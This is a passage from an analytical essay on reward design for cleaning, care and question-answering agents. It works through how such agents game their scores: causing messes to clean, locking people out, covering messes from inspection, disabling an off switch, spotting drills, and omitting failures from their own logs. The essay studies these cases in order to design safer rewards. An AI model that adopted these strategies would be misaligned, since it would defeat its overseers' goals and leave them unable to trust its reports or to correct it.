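| Chance of an unaided mess | Quiet shifts on which the robot must make a mess | Shifts on which it may lock the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | none |
| 0.2 | none | none |
| 0.8 | none | 75% |

Even a designer who knows p exactly cannot observe probabilities, so she has to enforce the demand by counting messes. Suppose a mess occurs in one shift in five, and she requires at least six messes in each month of 30 shifts, which is the expected number. A robot that never interferes will fall short in about 43% of months by chance. If falling short lowers its reward, the robot has a reason to tip the bucket in the last days of a slow month. She could lower the threshold to two messes, which a robot that never interferes would miss in only about 1% of months,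 but then the robot could clean two messes and lock the door until the month was over.

### Systems that defeat their own assumptions

Even in synthesis, a system that cannot set a request may be able to influence whether one arrives. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) examines specifications of the form "if the environment keeps its assumptions, the system keeps its guarantees". Its opening example is a coach who promises the team's owners to win a match if no player is injured. He can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring one of his own players in the last few minutes. The promise binds him only in a match without injuries, so an injury-free match is the trigger, and hurting a player is trigger avoidance.

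They also give a formal example, with requests r and grants g:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

X means "at the next step", and W, for "weak until", means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. The specification assumes that the environment keeps sending requests forever and that, after each request, it sends no new one before a grant. In return, the system must grant every request at the next step. Suppose that the system never grants anything. After the first request, the environment must either send another without a grant, which breaks the second assumption, or send no more, which breaks the first. An assumption fails either way, so the system satisfies the specification without granting anything.

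Bloem and colleagues list four goals for a good system. "Be Correct!" means keeping the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold, and it is the only goal that ordinary synthesis meets. "Don't be Lazy!" means keeping the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. For instance, an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes should not stop serving all of them when the 100th arrives. "Never Give Up!" means trying to keep guarantees that the system cannot enforce against the worst possible environment. "Cooperate!" means allowing or helping the environment to satisfy the assumptions. They illustrate three attitudes with payoffs, where only the order within each column matters.

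| Environment keeps assumptions | System keeps guarantees | Ordinary synthesis | "Don't be Lazy!" | "Cooperate!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under ordinary synthesis, a system that never grants does as well as one that grants every request. The "Don't be Lazy!" payoffs change this by giving 1 for withholding grants and 2 for granting. A run without any requests also gets a payoff of 2, because the guarantee G(r → X g) holds on it, so the system has no incentive to bring about requests. Nor do the payoffs discourage a system from preventing requests by some other means, as the robot can with its door.

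Bloem and colleagues discuss another remedy, strict implication, which is used for a common class of specifications. It reads the arrow between assumptions and guarantees more strictly and separates out safety rules, which are rules whose violation occurs at a definite moment. The system must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. A system that withholds grants fails because it breaks G(r → X g) one step after the first request, when the environment has broken no assumption.

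The remedy stops working if the guarantee is G(r → F g). A grant that must come "eventually" is never late at any step, so the system can withhold it forever without breaking its guarantee first. G(mess → F clean) has the same problem when runs have no end. A deadline, such as ten steps to clean up each mess, would turn it into a safety rule that strict implication can enforce.

The 2014 paper also describes work by D'Ippolito and colleagues, who define an assumption-preserving system as one that never prevents the environment from satisfying the assumptions made about it. An engineer can ensure this in advance by checking that the environment could satisfy them whatever the system did. The grant example fails this check because an environment that never receives a grant cannot keep sending requests. An office robot with a key to the door would also fail if the designer had assumed that messes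 keep occurring. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and many useful systems would fail it. The definition also doesn't forbid causing messes, so an assumption-preserving robot may still tip over its bucket.

Of the eleven approaches that the 2014 paper compares, none meets all four goals.

### Is helping requests to arrive solicitation?

"Cooperate!" covers both allowing the environment to keep its assumptions and helping it to do so. Allowing is not solicitation, since an arbiter that grants promptly only leaves its clients free to ask again, but helping can be. In the grant example, one of the assumptions is that requests never stop. Under the "Cooperate!" payoffs, a run in which the system grants every request earns 1 if the requests keep coming and 0.75 if they stop. A system that follows this ordering therefore has a reason to keep the requests coming. The health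 care robot would do this by offering its patient coffee all afternoon.

Bloem and colleagues have in mind a large system that engineers build in parts, where each part's assumptions describe how the other parts are expected to behave. In that setting, it is usually harmless for a part to help make its assumptions true. A component that stops sending the requests in its own specification has probably broken down, and the engineers want the whole system to work. But when a robot serves a patient, nothing is wrong if she has no requests. The assumption that she will keep making them describes the robot's workload, and nobody wanted it to be true for its own sake.

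Assume-guarantee synthesis, one of the approaches the paper compares, limits how far a system can depend on such help. Each component must satisfy its own specification when paired with any version of the other component that satisfies its own. If the patient's specification allows her to ask for nothing, the robot must work properly on days when she doesn't ask. But the robot can still offer coffee, and it has a reason to if it gets more reward on days when she accepts.

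## The case for scoring the state of the world instead of the response

A designer who worries about both locked doors and tipped buckets can score how clean the floor is instead of scoring clean-ups. Russell and Norvig (1995) give the classic argument for this in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Their example is an agent that vacuums a dirty floor. They suggest the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift as a plausible measure of its performance, but warn in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. The designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, although Russell and Norvig admit that this is harder than weighing dirt.

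A later edition of the chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, moved the warning into the main text and changed the trick, so that the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. It also proposed a better measure, which gives one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Its general rule is to base the measure on "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than on how the designer thinks the agent should behave. It dropped the remark that cleanliness is harder to measure.

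We can try their proposal on the office robot's 100-step shift, in which four messes appear without its help and each tip or clean-up takes one step and 0.1 of effort. When the robot earned 1 per clean-up, filling the rest of the shift with tipping and mopping raised its total from 3.6 to 42. If it instead earns 1 for every step on which the floor is clean, and each mess lies on the floor for one step, it earns 100 − 4 − 0.4 = 95.6 by cleaning only the four messes. Adding the 48 tip-and-mop loops lowers this to 38, because each loop removes one clean step and uses 0.2 of effort.

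The designer gets this result without having to think of buckets. A full cup left near the edge of a desk would lower the score in the same way, and nobody has to find out who put it there.

### Where paying per piece does no harm

The code that went with the textbook does reward the agent for collecting dirt. *The Vacuum World*, a Lisp program, sets up an 8 by 8 grid and gives each square a one-in-four chance of dirt. The agent gets 100 points for each piece of dirt, loses 1 point for each step, and loses 1,000 points if it doesn't finish where it started. The program places all the dirt before the run begins, and the agent can only suck, move forward, turn and shut off, so it can't add dirt or prevent it. If there are 16 pieces, no agent can score more than 1,600 points.

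Some bookkeeping explains why the payment is harmless here. Let D be the dirt on the floor at the start, A the dirt that the agent adds, B the dirt that anybody else adds, and R the dirt left at the end. Then

dirt collected = D + A + B − R.

In the vacuum world, A and B are zero and the agent cannot affect D, so each extra piece of dirt collected leaves one piece fewer on the floor. Rewarding dirt collected therefore ranks agents exactly as scoring the final floor would. The rankings can differ only when the agent can change A or B. It can then get more reward by adding dirt, which raises A, or by persuading people to walk in with muddy boots, which raises B.

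According to the program's description, the agent earns points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, but the code counts the pieces the agent is holding at scoring time. If somebody added an action for emptying the bag onto the floor, dumping the same dirt and collecting it again would earn nothing extra, because each piece would still count once. Carrying dirt in from outside would still raise the score. The code therefore prevents the trick in the later edition but not the one in the 1995 footnote.

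### A bicycle and a soccer robot

Trained agents ran into the same weakness early on. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. "Shaping", a term from animal training, means giving extra rewards along the way to a distant goal. The agent received an extra reward for driving towards the goal, which led it to ride in circles around its starting point.

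An agent rewarded for every metre it moved toward the goal, and not penalised for moving away, could earn reward by riding in circles. If it circled the start at a radius of 50 metres, its distance to the goal would vary between 950 and 1,050 metres, so each lap would take it 100 metres closer and 100 metres back. Ten laps would earn as much as riding straight to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell describe a similar case, in which David Andre and Astro Teller were training a robot to play soccer. Possession matters in soccer, so they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The account is brief and gives no figures, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

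Both agents earned reward for a response and found a way to make that response necessary again. Scoring states can also go wrong. If the trainers had given the soccer robot a point for every step on which it had the ball, it would have stopped vibrating, but it would also have had a reason never to shoot, because a shot gives the ball away. Possession is useful only as a means to scoring goals. A state score works as intended only if the designer wants the state for its own sake, or close to it.

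### Why the rewards cancel around a loop

Potentials, the remedy of Ng, Harada and Russell, give the agent an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, and these terms cancel around a loop. Suppose that later rewards count in full, so that γ = 1, and that the agent goes from state A to B to C and back to A. Its extra reward is

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

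Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If a run ends in a different state from the one it started in, only the first and last potentials remain, and the total is Φ(last) − Φ(first). For the bicycle, a natural potential is the negative of the distance to the goal. Each lap then earns 100 for the 100 metres of approach and loses 100 for the 100 metres of retreat.

When later rewards count for less, the reward at step t is multiplied by γ to the power t, and the extra rewards over n steps add up to

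γⁿΦ(last) − Φ(first).

If γ is below 1, the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so the extra reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an extra reward does not have this form, then adding it changes which policies are best for at least one combination of environment and original reward.

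The terms of the tip-and-clean loop also cancel with discounting, for example with γ = 0.9 and the same potentials as before, 0 for a clean floor and −1 for a floor with a mess.

- Tipping the bucket brings 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9.
- Mopping at the next step brings 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1, which counts as 0.9 because it comes one step later.

The two cancel, and the robot is left with the effort of tipping and mopping, 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 after discounting. If the robot instead tips the bucket and never mops, it receives 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1 on each step that the water stays there. Over an endless run, these rewards add up, after discounting, to exactly the 0.9 that the robot lost at the start, so the potentials alone give it no reason to clean.

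Adding potentials to a reward of 1 for every clean-up doesn't change the incentive. With γ = 1, the potentials cancel over the loop, which still earns 0.8. Potentials can fix the bicycle problem because the reward for approaching the goal was only a hint about how to reach it, and the goal mattered separately. When the reward for the response defines the goal, the designer has to replace it with a score for the state of the floor.

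On a shift of fixed length, the theorem holds if every run ends with the same potential, whatever the floor looks like. If a dirty floor keeps its −1 at the end of the shift, the rewards add up to a score for the final floor, which gives the robot a reason to clean. But the robot can then leave a mess made at nine in the morning until five in the afternoon without lowering its score. With one point per clean step, as in Russell and Norvig's later edition, every hour of delay lowers the score.

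Most studies of potentials have used grid worlds and other small problems, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested them on a humanoid robot. The robot learned only slightly faster with potentials than with ordinary extra rewards. However, the results with potentials were much less sensitive to the size of the rewards. We would expect this from the theorem, since a potential multiplied by ten is still a potential.

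### Locked doors and covered messes

The robot that Amodei and colleagues describe can also cheat when it is scored on the state of the floor. If it earns reward for an environment free of messes, it might close its eyes or cover the messes with materials it can't see through. That reward is much like the one Russell and Norvig recommend, except that it relies on the robot's own senses to detect messes.

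A perfect inspection would find a mess that a robot had covered, but it would give full marks to a robot that kept people out, because the floor really would be clean. The cleaning-robot examples in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* don't include this case. The paper comes closest when it points out that an agent that loses reward whenever the world differs from its initial state would resist every source of change, including the actions of other agents. An office at six in the morning is clean and empty, so a robot that tried to preserve that state would keep people out.

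In the 100-step shift, a robot that locks the door takes a 0.05 penalty but keeps the floor clean on all 100 steps, so it earns 99.95, compared with 95.6 for leaving the door open and cleaning up. If the robot needed three steps to deal with each mess instead of one, it would earn only 87.6 by cleaning, and locking the door would gain it 12.35 instead of 4.35. As under the original requirement, the worse the robot is at cleaning, the more reason it has to keep people out.

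Preventing a mess is sometimes desirable. A robot that puts a mat by the door in wet weather keeps the floor clean without mopping it, and most designers would welcome that. If the robot earned reward for each mess it cleaned, putting out the mat would reduce its reward. Any score that encourages the mat is likely to encourage the lock as well, unless another part of the score distinguishes them.

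### Measuring a clean floor

Weighing the dirt a robot collects takes one reading at the end of the shift. Russell and Norvig's later edition describes a vacuum world with two squares and 1,000 time steps, where awarding a point for each clean square at each step takes 2,000 readings. An 8-by-8 grid would take 64,000 over the same number of steps. A camera could supply these readings easily, but the robot would have to be unable to cover it or point it at the ceiling.

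The designer must also decide how to add the readings up. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 3. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom is worth 2.5, less than cleaning the kitchen alone, but a simplified score that gives one point per clean room would rank them the other way round. Adding up readings over time raises a similar question. Russell and Norvig note that an agent that does a mediocre job all day can have the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks, and they leave the reader to decide which is better.

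Amodei and colleagues observe that a reward based on what the robot sees and does can always, in principle, match the true objective, but is often too complicated to use. They also discuss combining easily measured signals with an occasional thorough check. The robot learns which signals, such as a person's reaction to the room, predict the result of the check. Hiding a mess under the rug would only make the person's reaction a worse guide to the true reward, so the robot would have no reason to do it.

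The less often an inspector checks for covered messes, the larger the deduction for one must be. Suppose that covering a mess saves the robot the 0.1 of effort that mopping takes, and that an inspector lifts the rug on one shift in fifty. The deduction must then exceed 5 to deter covering, which is more than the robot could lose by leaving a mess in plain view for four steps.

### Duties that leave nothing to inspect

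For an assistant that answers questions, the nearest equivalent of a clean floor is having no question waiting for an answer, which is true all day if nobody asks anything. A monitor that rewards the assistant for every step in that state works like the one that gave the cleaning robot its highest total on a run without a mess, so the assistant does best by discouraging questions.

A designer could score a deeper state, such as whether people know what they need to know, but she would have to test them to measure it. The assistant could also raise its score by lecturing people who hadn't asked for anything, which they may or may not welcome.

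Shutting down on request is even harder to score this way. Being off is no better than being on unless somebody has asked for it, so a score for being off would reward a robot that shuts itself down without being asked. Spills, fires and mechanical faults are different because they do harm whether or not anybody has a duty to deal with them, so a designer can score their absence or how quickly they end. A question does no harm in itself, so the score has to refer to whether somebody asked.

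### Charging for what avoidance costs other people

A defender of the state score has a natural reply to the objection that a robot could prevent spills by locking people out of the room. The owner of an office wants people working in a clean room, so under Russell and Norvig's rule she should score that, not cleanliness alone. The reward should therefore account for how the robot's avoidance of spills burdens other people.

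Suppose ten people come to the office during the shift, four of whom will each spill something, and the designer deducts a penalty for every person the robot turns away. Locking the door gained the robot 4.35, so a penalty above 0.435 per person keeps it from locking everybody out. A robot that could tell who was going to spill something could do better by turning away only those four. Each spill lowers its score by 1 for the lost clean step and 0.1 for effort, so the penalty must be above 1.1 to stop this. The table uses a penalty of 1.5 and assumes that turning one person away takes no effort.

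| What the robot does | 1 per mess cleaned | 1 per clean step | 1 per clean step, less 1.5 per person turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the four messes | 3.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Cleans them and adds 48 tip-and-mop loops | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Locks the door all shift | −0.05 | 99.95 | 84.95 |
| Turns away only the four who would spill | 0 | 100 | 94 |

Cleaning the four messes scores highest only with the charge. The designer also has more room for error in setting the charge than in setting a penalty for each mess, which had to fall in a narrow range. If a charge of 1.5 is enough, so is 3, because the robot gains nothing by bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed away. The main danger of a very high charge is that the robot would let people in when it shouldn't, such as when the floor is dangerously wet.

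Rewarding the robot for each person it serves, instead of penalizing it for each person it turns away, would again give it an incentive to cause the event it responds to. Someone who went out for a coffee and came back would count twice, so the robot could raise its score by sending people on errands. The number of people served is also a count of responses. It is safer to score whether the door is open to those who want to come in, which is a state of the world.

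But the penalty applies only when the robot turns somebody away at the door. The robot could leave a wet-floor sign in the doorway all day or run a loud vacuum cleaner during every meeting without being penalised. Amodei and colleagues raise the same difficulty about side effects in general. A designer can penalise a robot for knocking over a vase, but may not be able to identify and penalise every disruption it could cause.

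She also has to know how much clean floor would make up for each disruption. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), to avoid side effects, an agent must understand the value of everything in its environment relative to its objective, even the things its reward function leaves out. That is hard for people too. In ordinary tasks, however, the paper suggests that common sense may be enough to avoid damage. It also mentions inverse reward design, a method in which the agent treats the reward it was given as incomplete.

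Amodei and colleagues consider a more general penalty that doesn't require a list of harms. The agent loses reward according to how much the future under its policy differs from the future if it had acted passively, for example by standing still. This rule penalizes the robot for the locked door, the sign in the doorway and the tipped bucket. It also penalizes the robot for mopping the floor, because the mess would have stayed if the robot had stood still, so the reward for cleanliness has to outweigh that penalty. Passivity can be hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going. The designer no longer has to foresee every way of keeping people out, but she needs a model of what would have happened in the office without the robot's interference.

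## The case for counting only triggers the agent did not cause

A designer who makes the messes herself doesn't have to guess what would have happened in the office without the robot. If she knocks a cup onto the floor, she knows the robot didn't cause the spill, and she can do it as often as training requires. The spill is then an outside trigger, meaning that whether it happens doesn't depend on what the agent does.

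The robot can't affect such a trigger, so it has no reason to try. The designer can therefore train it on the plain requirement, G(mess → F clean), and drop the requirement that a mess occur, because the trainer already ensures that messes occur. The robot's inputs and outputs are then separated in the same way that prevents an arbiter from sending its own requests.

### Tools that fail on purpose

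*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen et al., 2026) used this method to train language models to work with unreliable software. The models handled simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer by calling tools, such as one that looks up a product. The trigger was a tool failure. On each call, a program between the model and the tool let the call through cleanly with probability 0.6, and otherwise picked one of nine faults. Six of these stopped the call and returned a message such as a timeout or a server error. The other three let the call run but returned incomplete, outdated or false data without warning.

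The trainers also decided in advance what each episode would require. In some, retrying could work. In others, one tool never worked and the model had to switch to another. In the rest, no approach worked, so the model should have stopped and passed the task on.

The reward did not depend on whether a tool had failed. A model earned up to 1 for completing its task, with deductions for long episodes and repeated calls, and at most 0.3 otherwise, depending on how many of the required actions it had taken. A failure only made the task harder, so a model had no reason to provoke one. Chen and colleagues also chose not to reward models for stopping when no route worked, because such a reward could encourage them to stop too early. A model could have earned it with a faked trigger, by acting as if every route had failed. Because they left this reward out, the experiment does not show whether the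 models learned when to stop.

On 402 tasks held out of training, the main model completed 64.3% before training when every tool worked and 20.1% when tools failed. After training, it completed 64.5% and 26.4%. A written guide listing substitute tools and how often earlier runs had recovered from each fault helped more when tools failed, raising the untrained model from 20.1% to 36.9%. The trained model with the guide reached 40.8%. The models also had the guide during training, because without it their attempts rarely contained enough successful recoveries to learn from. Supplying a trigger guarantees that the agent meets it, but not that the agent finds a good response. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the 6.3-point gain from training could be luck.

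Tool failures are not entirely independent of the model, since a tool can fail only when the model calls it. The program injected at most five random faults per episode, so a model could in principle make throwaway calls until it had used up all five and then do the real work with reliable tools. That would take at least 12.5 calls on average, and the deduction for long episodes starts after 12 steps, so this strategy would usually lower the reward. But a designer who caps the number of triggers should check that the agent can't gain reward by exhausting them.

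### Hazards on a simulated road

Researchers who train self-driving cars supply hazards in much the same way. According to *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), training on ordinary traffic, on scenarios of graded difficulty and on adversarial scenarios all use the same basic form of learning and differ mainly in how trainers choose the scenarios. The car meets more hazards because trainers put more of them in its way. The methods that generate these hazards usually optimise something like the collision rate, so the generating program does gain by causing them, but it is separate from the program that drives, and its hazards exist only in simulation.

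The results depend on how well the hazards match the weaknesses of the planner, the program that chooses the car's path. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared scenes designed for a particular planner with dangerous scenes not designed for any specific one.

| Planner | Collision rate, original | After training on untargeted scenes | After training on targeted scenes |
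|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 28.0% | 19.1% | 12.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 38.8% | 19.2% |

Targeting may not explain the whole difference, because the planners also learned from the untargeted scenes to copy a recorded path that did not react to the hazard. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), added hazards cut one planner's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2% but another's only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

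A trainer can put a hazard on the road but can't make the car drive up to it. A car that barely moves will rarely crash, so a low crash rate means little unless the car also completes its route. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), which used reinforcement learning, therefore reports both measures. Its method lowered the crash rate by 26% relative to ordinary adversarial training and increased the share of the route that the car completed.

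The cleaning robot could likewise avoid messes other than the trainer's. Suppose she drops a cup inside the room on half the shifts, while visitors still make a mess on one shift in five. With the earlier numbers, locking the door against visitors is still worth about 0.04 per shift, before subtracting what the robot loses by locking it. The robot gets plenty of practice at cleaning but has almost as much reason as before to avoid the messes she didn't make. For this reason, Bacchiani's audit distinguishes a duty that the environment forced an agent to exercise from one the agent exercised by choice.

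### Drills and real events

An agent can also learn to handle supplied triggers without learning to handle real ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in worked solutions to multiplication problems and small sudokus, and followed each mistake with a line admitting it and then the correct step. They did not train the models to write the wrong steps, because that would have taught them to make mistakes as well as correct them, much as a robot might learn to tip its bucket.

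The models then noticed planted mistakes far more often than natural ones, which Wu and colleagues collected from models trained only on correct solutions. One model noticed 94% of the planted mistakes in sudokus and 8% of the natural ones. Another noticed 83% of the planted mistakes in multiplication and 20% of the natural ones. The gap doesn't obviously come from planting the wrong kind of mistake, since the program that planted the multiplication mistakes could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models had not learned to deal with mistakes in the contexts where they naturally arise. The models were small and learned from examples. Wu and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to do better because it trains a model on its own mistakes.

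An agent that can tell a drill from a real event may respond only to drills. Most of the evidence that models suspect they are in a simulation comes from safety tests rather than training. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) tested several models in simulated environments. Most of them considered in a majority of runs whether the internet services they reached were simulated, but all but one wrote more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

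For rare triggers, staging them more realistically may not help. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in practice, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. The same reasoning applies to a robot that must respond to fires. Suppose that trainers stage a fire on 1 training shift in 100, that real fires occur on 1 working shift in 10,000, and that the robot initially considers training and work equally likely. When it sees a fire, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of a drill, even if staged fires look exactly like real ones. Staging fires less often would make each one more convincing, but the robot would get less practice.

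Replaying real events avoids some of this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took the openings of real conversations with earlier models and had a new model write the next reply. The new model suspected a test about as rarely as models do in ordinary use. But a replay contains only the triggers that people supplied, so triggers that are rare in the records are also rare in the replay. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) mentions a compromise called LURE, which replays a real agent session and adds the test request at the end.

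### Scoring the share of triggers answered

Once the robot is at work, the trainer can no longer supply every mess. One shortcut is to score the robot on its response rate, the share of messes it cleans, which removes the reward for making more messes of the same kind.

It does gain by making easier ones. Suppose that a mess appears on 20% of days and the robot cleans it 90% of the time, for a response rate of 90%. On each of the other days, it now spills a little water, which it cleans up 99% of the time. There is now a mess every day, and the robot cleans

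0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.972

of them, so its rate rises to 97.2%. It has not become any better at cleaning the messes that people make.

The robot can also raise its rate by avoiding hard messes. Suppose half of the messes people make are coffee, which the robot cleans 99% of the time, and half are paint, which it cleans 81% of the time. The average is still 90%. The table shows what happens over 100 days.

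| What the robot does | Messes | Messes cleaned | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves things alone | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Spills water on every quiet day | 100 | 97.2 | 97.2% |
| Turns away anyone with paint | 10 | 9.9 | 99% |
| Locks the door and spills water once | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |

A robot that locks everyone out for 100 days and mops up one puddle it made itself scores higher than a robot that does its job. The first robot avoids the triggers other people would cause and causes one of its own.

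If the designer scores each day separately, the cleanup rate on a day without a mess is zero divided by zero. She must again choose between rewarding the agent for locking the door to prevent messes and rewarding it for tipping over a bucket to make one.

### How a policy shapes the condition it is judged on

The response rate is a conditional probability, the probability that the robot cleans given that there is a mess:

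Pr(clean | mess) = Pr(mess and clean) / Pr(mess).

*Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2014) shows how to find the policy in an MDP that maximises such a ratio. The paper is for engineers who check the limits of a system's behaviour, but an agent that maximises its response rate is solving the same problem. The policy affects both the numerator and the denominator, so you can't find the best ratio by maximising the numerator and minimising the denominator separately.

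One of their results is that if the condition has already occurred, the best policy does all it can to succeed, which is what a designer wants, but if the policy has already succeeded, it does all it can to bring the condition about. Suppose that the robot can pack a spill kit only before the office opens, and the designer scores it by the share of spill days on which the kit was ready. If the robot has packed the kit, the best policy makes a spill as likely as possible. If it has not, a spill would only add to the denominator, so the robot does better to prevent spills by keeping people away from their coffee.

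To compute the best policy, Baier and colleagues change the model so that any run that misses the condition restarts. The ordinary probability of success in the changed model then equals the conditional probability in the original. A day without a mess doesn't count against the robot, because it gets another day. It can wait as long as it likes for the mess that suits it best, which is why the robot with one puddle in 100 days does so well.

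Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, use a different method that shows more directly what the response rate rewards. They prove that some policy reaches a rate of at least λ exactly when some policy that leaves a chance of a mess makes

Pr(mess and clean) − λ · Pr(mess)

zero or more. The expression is the expected reward of a robot that earns 1 for cleaning a mess and pays λ whenever one occurs. With λ = 0.9, an average mess is worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, a puddle of water is worth 0.09, and a paint spill costs the robot 0.09. Spilling water on the 80% of days that would have been quiet therefore earns 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072, which is the increase from 90% to 97.2%.

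Here λ has the same role as the earlier penalty d, which could not suit both coffee and paint. But the search for the best policy keeps raising λ until that policy only breaks even. In the example, this happens at λ = 0.99, where the robot loses 0.18 on every paint spill. So as an agent gets better at choosing its triggers, ordinary ones become worth less to it.

The problem disappears if the policy cannot affect the condition. If the trainer alone decides when a mess occurs and what kind it is, Pr(mess) is a constant, and the policy with the highest response rate also cleans the most messes. The response rate is therefore a reasonable score if it counts only the messes the trainer made.

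### Would the mess have happened anyway?

When nobody staged a mess, the designer can try to work out whether the robot caused it. A natural test credits a response only if the trigger would have occurred had the agent done nothing. Amodei and colleagues considered using the same comparison to penalize side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines, the states against which side effects are measured, in small grid worlds.

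If the baseline is the starting state, the agent again has a reason to resist changes that others make. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Under two of the three penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the dish off the belt so that the person couldn't eat it.

Their next baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The agent now leaves the sushi alone, but this baseline creates a new problem when a vase will fall off the belt and break unless the agent saves it. The agent takes the vase off to earn its reward, then puts it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

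The remaining baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. This removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks several steps later, doing nothing at the latest step would not have saved it. The correction is to project both possibilities into the future, with the agent idle in each, and compare the results. With this correction and a suitable measure of the difference, the agent behaved well in the sushi and vase worlds.

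A designer can turn each baseline except the starting state into a credit rule for the cleaning robot. The table applies these rules to four ways a mess might arise. The designer does not want the robot to earn credit for cleaning up in any of these cases.

| What the robot does | Idle all shift | Idle at the last step before the mess | Each action checked with its later effects |
|---|---|---|---|
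| Tips over its bucket | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| Leaves a cup near an edge, and it falls 20 steps later | No credit | Credit | No credit |
| Moves a cup away from an edge, then puts it back, and it falls 20 steps later | Credit | Credit | No credit |
| Ignores a dripping tap until there is a puddle | Credit | Credit | Credit |

The comparisons work fairly well when the agent causes the trigger directly, at least if the designer checks each action along with its later effects. They can also work when a robot only makes a mess more likely. In the earlier example, moving cups near the edges of desks raises the chance of a mess from 0.2 to 0.6, so the designer can give a robot that moved them 0.2/0.6, or a third, of the usual reward for each clean-up. If cleaning always succeeds, its expected reward is then 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, the same as if it had left the cups alone, and moving them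 gives it more mopping to do.

Checks for what an agent caused can still miss what it prevented. Krakovna and colleagues also tested an agent that could disable its off switch. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, penalties that counted every difference stopped it from disabling the switch, but penalties that counted only lost options did not. This is probably because an agent that can't be switched off has more options than one that stands still, so disabling the switch incurs no penalty for lost options.

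### Neglect

All three rules fail for the dripping tap, because the puddle would have formed even if the robot had done nothing. If the tap will leave three puddles over the shift, tightening it takes 0.1 in effort and earns nothing, while waiting and mopping up each puddle earns 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7. Putting a mat by the door in wet weather has the same drawback.

Krakovna and colleagues give a related example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but add that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

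In the office example, this would mean comparing the robot with a diligent cleaner, who would have tightened the tap. The puddles would not have formed, so the robot would earn nothing for mopping them up. But the designer must write down what a diligent cleaner does about taps, mats and wobbly shelves. If she forgets the shelves, the robot can earn credit by letting them fall and cleaning up the mess.

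### Asking a patient whether she wants coffee

The health care robot is a harder case because its trigger is a person's decision. Under the do-nothing comparison, the robot gets credit for bringing coffee only if the patient would have asked without being prompted. If she was going to ask at three o'clock and the robot offers at ten to three, the designer must decide whether her earlier request counts as the same one. If she wanted coffee but was too shy to ask, the robot gets no credit, even though its offer was kind. The comparison also can't determine whether the robot is permitted to offer coffee at all.

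The patient may also stop asking for coffee herself if the robot offers it every afternoon. After a month, she would not ask even without an offer, so the robot would earn no credit for coffee she has wanted all along.

### What the designer has to observe

The designer's easiest option is to stage the triggers herself. She needs a record of which messes she made, and the robot must not be able to read that record or guess its contents.

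Calculating a cleaning robot's response rate, the share of messes it cleans, requires a full count of the messes, including those it left on the floor. If the count comes from the robot's own log, the robot can raise its rate from 90% to 100% by not recording the two messes in twenty that it didn't clean. The count also has to show who caused each mess, because otherwise the robot can raise its rate by making messes that are easy to clean.

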